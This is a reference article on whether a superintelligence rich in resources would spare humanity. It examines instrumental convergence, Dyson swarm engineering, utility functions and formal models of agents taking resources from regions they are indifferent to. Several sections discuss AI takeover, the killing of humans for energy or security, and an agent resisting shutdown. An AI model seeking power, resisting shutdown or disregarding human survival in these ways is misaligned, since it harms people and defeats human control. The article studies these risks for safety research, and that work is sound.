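# Whether agents with abundant resources coexist with less capable agents

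## What the claim says and how to test it

When one party can take whatever it wants from another, the weaker party's survival depends on what the stronger one gains and loses by leaving it alone. Economists, conflict theorists and ecologists have all modelled this situation. A stronger agent is any individual, population or civilisation able to take what it wants, and a weaker agent is one unable to stop it. Most of the recent literature concerns artificial intelligence (AI). In that literature, the weaker agent is humanity and the stronger agent is a superintelligence, meaning an AI system or a population of AI systems far more capable than humans at nearly everything.

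A popular but disputed argument holds that a stronger agent's abundance keeps weaker agents safe. Abundance here means that everything the weaker agents need to live is a tiny share of what the stronger agent can use. This would be true of an agent that could harvest the light of whole stars, for instance with a Dyson swarm, a very large set of collectors in orbit around a star.

### The argument from abundance

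The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave a short version of the claim in a speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*: AIs will realise that most resources lie in space, beyond Earth's "thin film of biosphere", and will expand there. Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, grants that humans and AIs compete for land today but expects the competition to end. He thinks that once AIs find better energy sources in space, they may leave most of the Earth to people, with a border between the two like the treeline between forest and grass.

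A forum essay, *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, makes the strongest case for coexistence. It argues that asteroids, outer planets and open sunlight offer vastly more materials and energy than Earth does, so a superintelligence would use more resources fighting humans for Earth's share than getting the same materials elsewhere. The two economies therefore separate, and leaving weaker life alone becomes the efficient default, even for a superintelligence that isn't kind. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) compares this to nature reserves. If selfish humans can set aside large tracts of land, an AI with far more to spare should hardly see humans as competitors.

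### Three claims in one argument

This argument contains three claims that need separate evidence: that powerful agents lose little by sparing weaker ones, that they lose less by sparing them than by taking what they have, and that they will in fact spare them. Sparing means leaving or giving the weaker agents what they need to live, at some loss to the stronger agent.

Few people dispute that an agent with abundant resources could spare less capable agents by giving up a tiny fraction of those resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a superintelligence to kill everyone, calculates the fraction himself in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm wide enough to light the Earth would take less than a billionth of the energy the swarm collects, about the same proportion as $77 out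 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune.

Abundant resources elsewhere in the Solar System do not give a stronger agent a reason to spare Earth, though. Nate Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the agent can harvest both the Sun and the living matter on Earth. Taking the biosphere is worthwhile if it yields more energy than it takes to collect, regardless of what is available elsewhere. Having to fight for it could change that, which is why *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* relies so heavily on conflict. But an agent able to take asteroids apart would probably win such a fight with little effort. When a reader objected that seizing human resources would barely amount to competition for a superintelligence, the author agreed, and answered that Earth need only be slightly harder to dismantle than other matter "to buy time", which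 is much less than a stable separation.

Whether powerful agents will spare anyone depends on their motives. Yudkowsky argues that whether Arnault would give someone $77 depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on his having $170 billion. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point with the example of a pile of forty-one stones. People could keep such a pile at home with almost no effort or expense, but hardly anybody does.

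Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend), drew a different conclusion from the small amounts involved. In his reply to Soares, he guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. Even a very slight preference for or against human survival would outweigh that gain, so the argument should be about slight preferences. Both men can be right, because the small size of the gain matters only if the agent has some preference about human survival. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, estimates that if AIs with unintended goals seize effectively all power, human extinction is about 25 per cent likely and the expected death toll is about half of the people then alive. The notes stress that these figures are guesses, but they fall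 well short of certainty in either direction.

### What counts as coexistence

Coexistence here means that the weaker agents stay alive over the long run, whatever share of resources or power they keep. Very different lives fit that definition, and all of them require the stronger agents to keep using some resources, which extinction would not. Keeping the Earth as it is, with its oceans and forests, would take the most, though Redwood Research expects that to be probably less than a billionth of the resources the AIs will ever reach. Letting industry boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while humans live on in shelters would take less. Scanning human brains and running the people as uploads, digital copies of their minds, would take less still, perhaps a trillionth of the AIs' resources or less.

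Whether an outcome counts as survival or extinction depends partly on definitions. Redwood Research counts an uploaded person as alive if they consent or would consent on reflection, and as dead otherwise. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of them, which he counts as killing the originals. If everyone lives out a normal lifespan but no new generation follows, that is not coexistence in the sense above, because the population ends. Redwood Research would also call it extinction if the takeover caused it and the last person died within 300 years. A commenter on Soares's post excluded this case when estimating the odds of mass killing.

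Humans could also survive without keeping power. Another forum essay, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, is named for this outcome, in which humans live on but AIs run everything permanently. Survival doesn't guarantee a decent life either. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models a superintelligence that tries to acquire as much as it can and finds that it often stops short of taking everything. Of his three cases, people are best off when they can flee to rival AIs, worse off under a single ruler with a lasting interest in their output, and worst off under one with no long-term stake in them.

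People who argue about coexistence are often asking different questions. Soares says that a small human future in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid matters little to him compared with losing the rest of the universe. One of his readers replied that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die. A successful argument from abundance would reassure that reader but would not address Soares's worry.

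### Why an indifferent agent would want the resources

An indifferent agent gives no weight, for or against, to the weaker agents' survival as such. The main reason to doubt that it would leave them in peace is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and safety.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that values only winning at chess. Even if it doesn't dislike people, it has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would then win no more games. It also has a reason to acquire more space, time, matter and free energy, because these would help it win more games, and its goal gives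 no weight to the harm this might do to whoever holds them now.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its standard wording. He expected many intelligent agents to pursue what he called convergent instrumental values, which are means that would help an agent achieve many different goals in many circumstances. His account of what happens when resources become easy to get counts against the argument from abundance. After an agent has built one probe that can copy itself, it can collect more matter with almost no further effort, so it has a reason to do so even if it has little use for the extra matter. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use the rest of the cosmos to defend that planet and compute how best to use it. The agents that end up with whole stars will tend to be those that had a reason to keep acquiring resources.

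Bostrom himself warned that the presence of rivals complicates the thesis in poorly understood ways, and that it predicts which means an agent will value but not its particular actions. An agent may want resources in general and still find that Earth's are not worth the effort of taking. Philosophers have since tested the thesis formally, including Gallow in *Instrumental Divergence*. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the thesis contains at least some truth but may often predict little, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing its goals. He finds it more informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and a stronger agent with stars to harvest has such a chance.

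### An inequality for keeping the accounts

The considerations so far fit on two sides of a ledger. The stronger agent spares the weaker agents when

$$V + W + F \;\ge\; R + D + S$$

where every term is a share of the stronger agent's eventual resources:

- $V$ is the value it puts on their survival, for whatever reason;
- $W$ is the value of the work they do for it;
- $F$ is the cost of taking by force, which it saves by not attacking;
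- $R$ is the resources it forgoes, such as sunlight, land and matter;
- $D$ is the cost of delay, what it loses by expanding more slowly so as not to kill them;
- $S$ is the security risk, the expected loss from harm that they, or something they build, might later do to it.

The inequality was devised for this reference and does not appear in the works cited above. It assumes that the agent carefully weighs gains and losses and values every extra unit of resources as much as the last, which is false of some possible agents. The inequality helps separate the three claims. The claim that sparing takes few resources means that $R + D + S$ is small. The claim that sparing takes fewer resources than taking means, for an indifferent agent with no use for human work, that $F$ alone is at least $R + D + S$. The claim that powerful agents will spare means that the whole inequality holds for the agents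 that actually come to exist.

An invented example shows how little it takes to change the result. The figures below are in ten-billionths of the stronger agent's eventual resources.

| Case | V | W | F | R | D | S | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent agent, Earth left alone | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 10 | takes |
| Slight preference for survival | 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 10 | spares |
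| Same preference, more dangerous humans | 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 11 | 13 | takes |
| Same preference, humans moved to shelters | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 | spares |

An indifferent agent takes the Earth even though sparing it would mean giving up only a billionth of everything the agent will ever have, because that billionth is more than it would save by sparing the Earth. The agent spares the Earth if it values doing so at eight ten-billionths of its resources, a share equal to less than a hundredth of a cent for a household that spends $100,000 a year. If the security risk then rises by three ten-billionths, the agent goes back to taking the Earth.

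If the agent cares only that humans survive, moving them to shelters leaves it six ten-billionths ahead, while leaving the Earth alone leaves it one ten-billionth ahead, so it moves them. Moving them doesn't reduce the force it needs, because it still has to take the land. A preference strong enough to keep people alive may be far too weak, or too unspecific, to preserve anything else they value.

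The terms also differ in how long they last. $W$ depends on whether human work is still useful, and $F$ on whether humans can still resist. Bostrom warned about agents that cooperate for such reasons. An agent that wants only to compute digits of pi may treat people well while that helps, but once it expects to compute more digits by destroying people, its conduct "would instantly take a sinister turn".

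The terms of the inequality are shares of the stronger agent's total resources, so abundance changes them by enlarging that total. If the total grows a thousandfold while the Earth stays the same, $R$ falls a thousandfold, but so do $W$ and $F$, and the balance among the three doesn't change. A month's delay, however, loses roughly the same fraction of a large total as of a small one. Whether greater wealth helps the weaker agents therefore depends heavily on the form of $V$. If the stronger agent would give up a fixed share of whatever it owns to spare them, sparing them becomes easier as it grows richer. If it values their survival at a fixed amount, $V$ shrinks along with $R$, $W$ and $F$, and the delay weighs more heavily than before.

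## The energy needed to keep weaker life going

Energy is the most easily quantified thing a stronger agent gives up by sparing weaker ones. The Sun gives off about $3.8\times10^{26}$ watts. A person turns food into heat at about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about $8\times10^{11}$ watts. People also run machines, and the world's present energy use is about $2\times10^{13}$ watts, 25 times what their bodies need. The sunlight reaching the Earth, which warms the oceans, moves the air and grows every plant, is far greater than both.

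An agent that spreads beyond the Solar System has more energy available. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) puts the number of stars in the Milky Way at about 250 billion. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun. If the average star gives a tenth of the Sun's light, which is a rough assumption, the whole galaxy gives about $10^{37}$ watts.

| What the stronger agent leaves or supplies | Watts | Share of the Sun's output | Share of the galaxy's starlight |
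|---|---|---|---|
| Food energy for 8 billion people | $8\times10^{11}$ | $2\times10^{-15}$ | $8\times10^{-26}$ |
| World energy use today | $2\times10^{13}$ | $5\times10^{-14}$ | $2\times10^{-24}$ |
| All the sunlight reaching the Earth | $1.7\times10^{17}$ | $4.5\times10^{-10}$ | $2\times10^{-20}$ |
| The whole output of the Sun | $3.8\times10^{26}$ | 1 | $4\times10^{-11}$ |

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the first row to dispute the argument from abundance. Human bodies use 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight falling on the Earth, so an agent that wanted people alive could sustain them on that sunlight alone, and the size of the Solar System would make no difference. This holds for human bodies, but less well for the living world around them, which uses the full $1.7\times10^{17}$ watts. An agent confined to the Earth could spare the biosphere only by giving up most of its energy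 supply, whereas an agent with a Dyson swarm would give up less than a billionth.

The last row is the most favourable to coexistence. An agent with the whole galaxy would give up a smaller share of its energy by leaving the Sun entirely alone than an agent with only one star would give up by leaving the Earth its sunlight. Spreading also takes little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that launching small self-copying probes at every galaxy within reach would take at most about six hours of the Sun's output. But the probes take a very long time to arrive, and until then the Sun is by far the largest source of energy nearby.

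### How a Dyson swarm would darken the Earth

Armstrong and Sandberg asked whether humans could build a swarm with foreseeable technology. In their design, light mirrors orbit the Sun at about Mercury's distance and concentrate sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. A sphere of that radius has an area of $4.2\times10^{22}$ square metres. Spreading half of Mercury's mass over that area would give nearly 4 kilograms of mirror per square metre. This is equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick, which is much thicker than a mirror needs to be. They assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power.

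The material comes from taking Mercury apart, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. Machines use the power to throw rock into space and turn it into collectors, which send back power to remove more rock. A tenth of the energy goes into lifting material, and each batch takes five years to become working collectors. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

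The mirrors lie between the Sun and the Earth, so a complete swarm blocks the Earth's sunlight. Because the last batches take five years to process, daylight would hold almost steady for about three decades and then collapse within roughly four years. People who judged the danger by how much the Sun had dimmed so far would have very little warning.

Four years is probably too fast for the last stage. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves worry about cooling the planet's core, and a blogger, thequantummilkman, set out to criticise the plan in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. Overcoming Mercury's gravity takes $1.8\times10^{30}$ joules, and on the stated assumptions nine times as much energy goes into processing and losses. If only a hundredth of that extra energy turned into heat at the planet over four years, a rough calculation shows that the surface would have to reach about 4,000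 kelvin to radiate it away, which is above the boiling point of iron. Unless nearly all the processing happened elsewhere, the final stage would take a century or more, and the Earth would darken more gradually but reach the same end state.

A darkened Earth would still be warmer than deep space, because the swarm has to shed its waste heat as infrared radiation. If it did so evenly, the Earth would receive at least two-thirds as much power as before. But plants can't grow on infrared, so the food chain would still fail.

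Collectors can sit outside the Earth's orbit. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, studied swarms of silicon solar cells, which lose efficiency as they get hot. A closed shell at Mercury's distance would run at about 360 °C. Peters finds that only a sphere beyond the Earth's orbit would keep the cells cool enough while letting life on Earth continue. One of his designs, a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, would turn 4 per cent of the Sun's output into electricity, nearly 800,000 times the world's present energy use, and warm the Earth by less than 3 degrees.

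An agent that depended on silicon cells would thus have its own engineering reason to build where the swarm would not shade the Earth. That reason is weak, because Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors and heat engines would produce about eight times as much power closer to the Sun. A complete sphere beyond the Earth's orbit would also trap heat around the planet. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* gives Peters's figure for the warming as 140 degrees.

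### The size of the gap

The Earth covers about $4.5\times10^{-10}$ of the sky as seen from the Sun. Published discussions usually take this as the fraction of the Sun's output lost by leaving a gap in the swarm. That fraction of sunlight does reach the Earth, but a gap covering the same fraction of the sky at Mercury's distance would be only about 5,000 kilometres across. Anyone on Earth would see about one thirty-thousandth of the Sun's face through it, so the planet would be nearly dark.

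The Sun is much wider than the Earth, and light from its whole face has to get through. Mercury's distance is 0.39 of the way from the Sun to the Earth, so by similar triangles the hole needs a width of

$$0.61 \times 1{,}392{,}000\ \text{km} \;+\; 0.39 \times 12{,}700\ \text{km} \;\approx\; 860{,}000\ \text{km}.$$

The hole takes up about $1.4\times10^{-5}$ of the sphere, 30,000 times the usual figure of about half a billionth. Nearly all the light leaving the hole misses the Earth. The loss is still small, at around a seventy-thousandth of the Sun's output.

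The hole also has to follow the Earth. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that this is possible but awkward, because collectors closer to the Sun must move faster than the Earth to stay in orbit. At Mercury's distance an orbit takes 88 days, so a hole made by leaving out some collectors would drift off the line between the Sun and the Earth in about seven hours.

One proposed remedy is to leave a ring-shaped gap in the sphere, in the plane of the Earth's orbit, so that the Earth always faces part of it. If the Sun were a point, the gap would take up about 0.004% of the sphere. Because the Sun is not a point, the gap has to be 860,000 kilometres wide, which takes up about 0.7%.

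Freely orbiting collectors can't cover the rest of the sphere and also leave the ring empty. The plane of any orbit around the Sun passes through the Sun, so a collector on a tilted orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice on every circuit. Collectors could turn edge-on as they cross, so that they cast almost no shadow, but if they can do this, the ring doesn't have to stay empty. They need to turn only while they are between the Sun and the Earth. A collector orbiting in the Earth's plane would turn edge-on for about seven hours every 116 days, and the total loss would go back down to $1.4\times10^{-5}$.

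Collectors could also hover instead of orbiting. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) studies a "Dyson bubble", a cloud of reflectors that hover because the pressure of sunlight balances the Sun's gravity. It finds the simplest static arrangements unstable, though its title says that bubbles can be stable. A hovering mirror can weigh only about 1.5 grams per square metre, over two thousand times less than Armstrong and Sandberg's material allows. A bubble could let sunlight reach the Earth by keeping a ring open permanently or by moving a hole slowly round with the planet. The paper also allows that the builders may have used up the star's planets as raw material, in which case the Earth would no longer exist.

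### Catching the light that misses the Earth

Collectors farther out could recover most of the light a ring lets through. A belt of them at 2.13 AU, Peters's distance, would have to be about 11 million kilometres wide, because light from the two edges of the Sun spreads out after passing through the ring. The belt would have an area of about $2.2\times10^{22}$ square metres, half that of the entire inner swarm, but would catch less than one per cent of the Sun's light.

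The belt would soon return the energy spent on it. pv magazine reports that Peters's partial sphere covers 22 per cent of the surface at that distance. Together with his figures for mass and power, this implies less than half a kilogram of silicon per square metre and an efficiency of about 18 per cent. Moving such a panel out from Mercury's distance takes about $4\times10^8$ joules per square metre, which the panel would generate in about seven months. Manufacturing would take more energy, but a swarm can run for billions of years. The belt would catch nearly all the light that misses the Earth. Because its cells are less efficient than the inner swarm's, it would recover a little over half of the lost power, though better cells would recover more.

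The case for a belt is much weaker if the hole moves. The belt would have to be just as large, because the beam sweeps all the way round it each year, but it would catch only about 1/540 as much light. Each panel would take about three centuries to generate the energy used to haul it. A patient agent might still build the belt, but with cells like these it would recover only a little over half of the lost power. The remaining loss would be more than 10,000 times the sunlight that lands on the Earth.

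### Waste heat and upkeep

A gap in the swarm would let sunlight reach the Earth but wouldn't stop the Earth from overheating. If the swarm powers computers, nearly all the energy it collects ends up as infrared. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that an Earth with a gap would receive a similar amount of infrared in addition to its full sunlight. Temperature rises roughly as the fourth root of the power received, so doubling the power would raise the Earth's average from 15 °C to about 70 °C, not counting any feedback from extra water vapour.

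The agent could point its radiators away from the Earth, or put up a shield that blocks infrared and lets visible light through. The shield would have to be much wider than the planet, because a swarm at Mercury's distance would fill about 45 degrees of the Earth's sky. Neither measure would use much of the swarm's energy. But sparing the Earth would affect the design of a large part of the swarm, and an agent that only left a hole for sunlight would kill nearly everything on the surface.

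Everything in the swarm also needs constant steering, whether or not there is a gap. *Ground to Dust* (Lacki, 2025) calculates how long an uncontrolled swarm lasts. In a full swarm on random orbits at the Earth's distance, a typical collector would hit another within about two months. Fragments from the first collisions would then break up the rest within days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) suggests confining the collectors to separate circular belts whose orbits don't cross. That helps for a while, but Lacki finds that the pull of planets or companion stars can make orbits cross within some millions of years, and that sunlight can also disturb them.

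Keeping a gap open adds little work, since the agent must already track and steer every collector. But the agent prevents collisions to protect its own property, whereas a collector that fails to turn edge-on only dims the Earth. An agent that had lost interest in the Earth would have no reason to fix it.

### Taking the Sun apart

All of this assumes that the agent leaves the Sun burning and competes only for its light, but it might prefer to take the Sun's fuel. Star lifting means drawing matter out of a star, for instance to fuse the hydrogen in reactors. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions star lifting as a way to capture almost all the energy of fusion, most of which is otherwise wasted inside the star. The Sun will also leave most of its hydrogen unburnt. Fusing all the hydrogen it now has would release about fifteen times the energy it will radiate over its remaining five billion years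 or so.

Taking the whole Sun apart would take as much energy as it now emits in tens of millions of years. The process could power itself, because fusing one kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to lift about 3,000 kilograms off the Sun's surface. The speed is much more doubtful. A forum post, *on eating the sun*, treats 10,000 years as a very conservative estimate, but finishing in that time would require machinery that can handle thousands of times the Sun's present power.

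If such an agent left the Sun alone, it would give up more than nine-tenths of the energy in the Solar System's largest fuel store, rather than only a small fraction of the Sun's light. But it could replace all the sunlight that now reaches the Earth with reactors burning about 270 kilograms of hydrogen a second. Over five billion years, these would use about two parts in 100 billion of the Sun's mass, or a few times that with realistic losses. The agent would also have to keep the Earth in a suitable orbit, because the planet would drift outward if the lifted matter left the inner Solar System.

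People might not agree to have the Sun dismantled and replaced with an artificial one. A commenter on *on eating the sun* very much doubted that a majority would ever vote for it. But their consent matters only if the agent gives it some weight. Replacing the Sun also takes more active care than leaving its light unblocked, because the agent would have to build a power source for the Earth and run it for as long as anyone lived there.

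An agent could also withhold sunlight to save fuel. *Preserving the Sun from the Cold by a Perfectly Reflecting Dyson Sphere* (2022) calculates that a shell reflecting all the Sun's light back at it would make the Sun swell, cool at its centre and burn more slowly. With a large enough shell, the Sun could last vastly longer. SC2_Alexandros (2025) argues that any superintelligence planning over such spans would dim the Sun by removing mass, even if its goal were to preserve humanity for as long as possible, and that this would freeze the biosphere. The essay estimates that halving a star's mass cuts its light to an eleventh and makes it last almost six times as long.

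That estimate rests on the essay's rule for stars of two to twenty solar masses, so it doesn't apply directly to the Sun. The conclusion about the biosphere doesn't follow either, because an agent that wanted humans to last could dim the Sun and light the Earth by other means, using the small amount of fuel calculated above. Saving fuel does lengthen the time over which the Earth draws on the store. Lighting the Earth for a thousand times as long takes a thousand times as much hydrogen, about two parts in 100 million of the Sun's mass.

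### Lamps instead of sunlight

Artificial light would also take less energy than a gap while the Sun is burning. The agent could close the swarm and beam light to the Earth from its outer side. At the one-third efficiency that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, and with no further lamp losses, replacing all the Earth's sunlight would take $1.3\times10^{-9}$ of the Sun's output. That is about three times the light the Earth receives, but some 10,000 times less than a plain moving hole lets out. The swarm's infrared would supply much of the warmth, so the lamps could provide just the visible light that plants use.

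Keeping only the people alive would take far less energy. If growing one unit of food energy under lamps takes a hundred units of electricity, because of losses in the lamps, the leaves and the inedible parts of the plant, each person needs 10 kilowatts for food, and 8 billion people need $8\times10^{13}$ watts. Adding today's energy use brings the total to about $10^{14}$ watts of electricity, which takes about $3\times10^{14}$ watts of sunlight to generate, or $8\times10^{-13}$ of the Sun's output. The hundredfold loss is an assumption, but even if it were ten times worse, people would need less than a fiftieth of the light that now falls on the planet, and forests, oceans and wild animals account for nearly all the rest.

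The invented agent in the ledger above valued human survival at eight ten-billionths of its resources. If the Sun's output were all it would ever have, that share would supply food and power for everyone a thousand times over. It would fall somewhat short of supplying full artificial daylight, and it would be less than a ten-thousandth of the energy needed for a plain moving hole. If the agent instead expected to use the starlight of the whole galaxy, the same share would be twenty times the energy it would give up by leaving the Sun alone.

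## Whether plenty makes an agent stop wanting more

In a Twitter thread that MIRI reposted on its website, Yudkowsky argued that we shouldn't expect a rich agent to use even the tiny share of a star's output needed to keep people alive. He compared this to Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion but won't spend $77 on a purpose that doesn't interest him. The comparison allows that Arnault may have done some good, and that he might spend $77 on something he liked. Even if Arnault gave $77 each to purposes picked at random, any particular purpose would be unlikely to receive it, because he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them and there are far more possible purposes than that.

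An agent that built a Dyson swarm inside the Earth's orbit without considering the Earth would take the planet's sunlight, even though it would gain little. The Earth's share of the Sun's light is like 0.005 cents to someone with $100,000. People ignore such sums because picking them up takes more effort than they are worth. With a Dyson swarm, however, sparing the Earth takes effort, because the swarm darkens the planet unless its builder turns the collectors edge-on or supplies light in some other way.

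Soares's point that the agent can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere depends, though, on whether collecting the living matter on Earth yields more energy than it uses. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living things. Over all the world's land, this chemical energy comes to about $1.5\times10^{22}$ joules, which the Sun gives off in 40 microseconds. They think harvesting it would still yield a net gain, since humans already live off a surplus from the biosphere. But it equals only about a day of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so nearly all the energy an agent gives up by sparing the planet is sunlight.

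### What the last share is worth

How much an agent gains from that sunlight depends on its utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent values it. Let $x$ be all the power the agent could have, $e$ the $1.7\times10^{17}$ watts of sunlight that reach the Earth, and $u$ the utility function. Taking the sunlight raises the agent's utility by

$$G = u(x) - u(x-e) \approx e\,u'(x),$$

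where $u'(x)$ is the value of one more unit of power to an agent that already has $x$. With linear utility, every watt is worth as much as the one before. With logarithmic utility, every doubling is worth the same, so an extra watt is worth half as much to an agent with twice the power. A satiable goal is one that a finite amount of resources can fully meet, and beyond that amount an extra watt is worth nothing. The table measures $x$ in units of the Sun's output.

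| Utility function | Gain for an agent with the Sun | Gain for an agent with the galaxy's starlight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: $x$ | $4.5\times10^{-10}$ | $4.5\times10^{-10}$ |
| Logarithmic: $\ln x$ | $4.5\times10^{-10}$ | $2\times10^{-20}$ |
| Bounded but always rising: $x/(x+1)$ | $1.1\times10^{-10}$ | $7\times10^{-31}$ |
| Satiable: rises until $x = 0.1$, then stays flat | 0 | 0 |

Each function has its own scale, so the figures can only be compared within a row. The figures cover the light that lands on the Earth. An agent that lit the planet through a plain moving hole would lose about 30,000 times as much power.

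When an agent with logarithmic utility goes from owning one star to owning a galaxy, its gain from additional resources shrinks by a factor of 26 billion but stays above zero. The gain stays above zero for any utility function that always rises, including a bounded one that approaches a maximum without reaching it.

Suppose the agent also gets a fixed amount of utility, $v$, from human survival. If nothing else affects the choice, it spares the Earth when $v$ is at least $G$. With logarithmic utility, a $v$ of $10^{-15}$ is far too small to stop an agent with one star, but about 50,000 times larger than needed to stop an agent with a galaxy. With linear utility, the $v$ needed is the same however rich the agent is. If $v$ is zero, an agent whose utility always rises with resources takes the sunlight at any level of wealth, so abundance can make a weak reason to spare the Earth sufficient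 only if the agent already has that reason.

This explains why some agents would give up a fixed share of what they own and others a fixed amount, which the ledger above left open. An agent with logarithmic utility that gives up a share $s$ of its resources loses $-\ln(1-s)$ in utility, which is almost exactly $s$ when $s$ is small. It will therefore give up a share of about $v$ to keep humans alive, however much it owns. An agent with linear utility will give up only a fixed amount, which becomes a smaller share of its resources as it grows richer.

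Diminishing returns don't protect weaker agents from a stronger one that is indifferent to them. They make the sunlight less valuable to the stronger agent, but they also reduce the harm from a small fight or a short delay by the same factor, so the trade-off doesn't change. Large losses, however, matter more to an agent with diminishing returns than to one with linear utility. On a scale where small losses matter equally to both, losing half of everything lowers linear utility by 0.5 and logarithmic utility by 0.69. If humans pose a small risk of a very large loss, an agent with diminishing returns therefore has more reason to get rid of them.

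### Goals that can be completed

An agent stops gaining from more resources only when it is fully satisfied. Bostrom doubted that even a modest goal would lead to this. *Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, its senses or memory might still be wrong about the number. It always values becoming more certain over stopping, so it keeps building equipment to check.

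A rough calculation shows how strong this motive is. Suppose that the agent's remaining doubt is inversely proportional to the power it uses for checking, and that its doubt is one in a trillion when it uses the Sun's whole output. Taking the sunlight that reaches Earth would then reduce the doubt by about $4.5\times10^{-22}$. The goal is satiable, but the agent behaves as if it had a bounded utility function that always rises with more power. It therefore takes the sunlight if it cares about nothing else and doing so has no drawbacks.

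Even a tiny risk can outweigh a gain that small, however. A one in $10^{21}$ chance that dismantling the Earth would destroy the paperclips would be enough to stop the agent. But if the agent sees a one-in-a-billion chance that humans will one day destroy the paperclips, that risk matters to it about two trillion times more than the sunlight does. An agent that has nearly completed its goal therefore has hardly any reason to take the Earth for its energy, but it may have a much stronger reason to make sure that nobody there can ever interfere.

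Bostrom's example assumes that an agent has a reason to act whenever it can make success even slightly more likely. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's case for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. One account is that an agent promotes a goal by making it more likely to be achieved, but philosophers have proposed others.

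Designers could also tell the agent to stop once it is, for example, 99.9 per cent sure of reaching its goal. The economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1956 that agents might "satisfice", or accept any plan that is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that this may not be safe, because building a powerful agent that never stops is also a reliable way to pass the threshold. Yudkowsky compares the satisficing agent to a very lazy person who can make genies that aren't lazy, and who might find that making one takes the least effort. Whether a satisficing agent would build an agent that never stops depends on how it chooses among plans that are good enough. If it picked the plan that changed the world least, it would have no reason to build one.

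### A model of an agent with many regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a formal model to examine claims like that of the physicist Frank Tipler, who held that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will simply leave humanity alone. The universe in their model consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. That action, together with the region's present state, determines the region's next state and the resources that the agent gets back. Resources include technology as well as energy and matter, so an agent may have to build spacecraft before it can act in distant regions. The agent's utility is a sum over the regions,

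$$U = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + \dots + U_n(s_n),$$

where $s_i$ is the final state of region $i$, and the agent follows whichever possible plan makes $U$ largest. It is indifferent to a region if $U_i$ is the same for every state of that region.

The paper's central idea is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that returns everything it uses and at some point yields something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels take energy to make but later return it. The first theorem is that if an agent is indifferent to a region and can have a cheap lunch there using only resources that its best plan leaves idle, then at least one of the agent's best plans includes taking something from the region.

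The second theorem is stronger. If the proceeds of the cheap lunch would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, all of its best plans take something from the region. The agent can improve any plan that leaves the region alone by adding the cheap lunch and spending the proceeds elsewhere, because the region still adds the same constant to $U$ while the other regions add more than before.

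A third theorem covers agents that care about the region. If the region's best and worst states differ in value to the agent by $\Delta$, the agent still takes something from it whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than $\Delta$. So an agent leaves an occupied region alone only if it values the region's state enough, if taking from the region would bring no net gain in resources, or if it has no use for more.

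The theorems prove only that the agent will take something from the region, not that it will strip the region bare. Putting one solar panel in a desert counts as taking something, and so does trading with the inhabitants at a profit. The agent will take everything only if it always has a use for more.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares show this with a toy universe of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it a unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible everywhere except in region $h$, where the humans live. It is indifferent to what happens in $h$.

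Suppose that $h$ holds 100 bits and the other regions hold 600 ones and 400 zeros. If the agent spares $h$, it does best by burning 200 of the zeros and turning the other 200 into ones, which gives it 800 ones. If it burns $h$ as well, it ends up with 850. It has plenty of fuel elsewhere, but it still gains by burning $h$, because it can then burn less of the regions it cares about.

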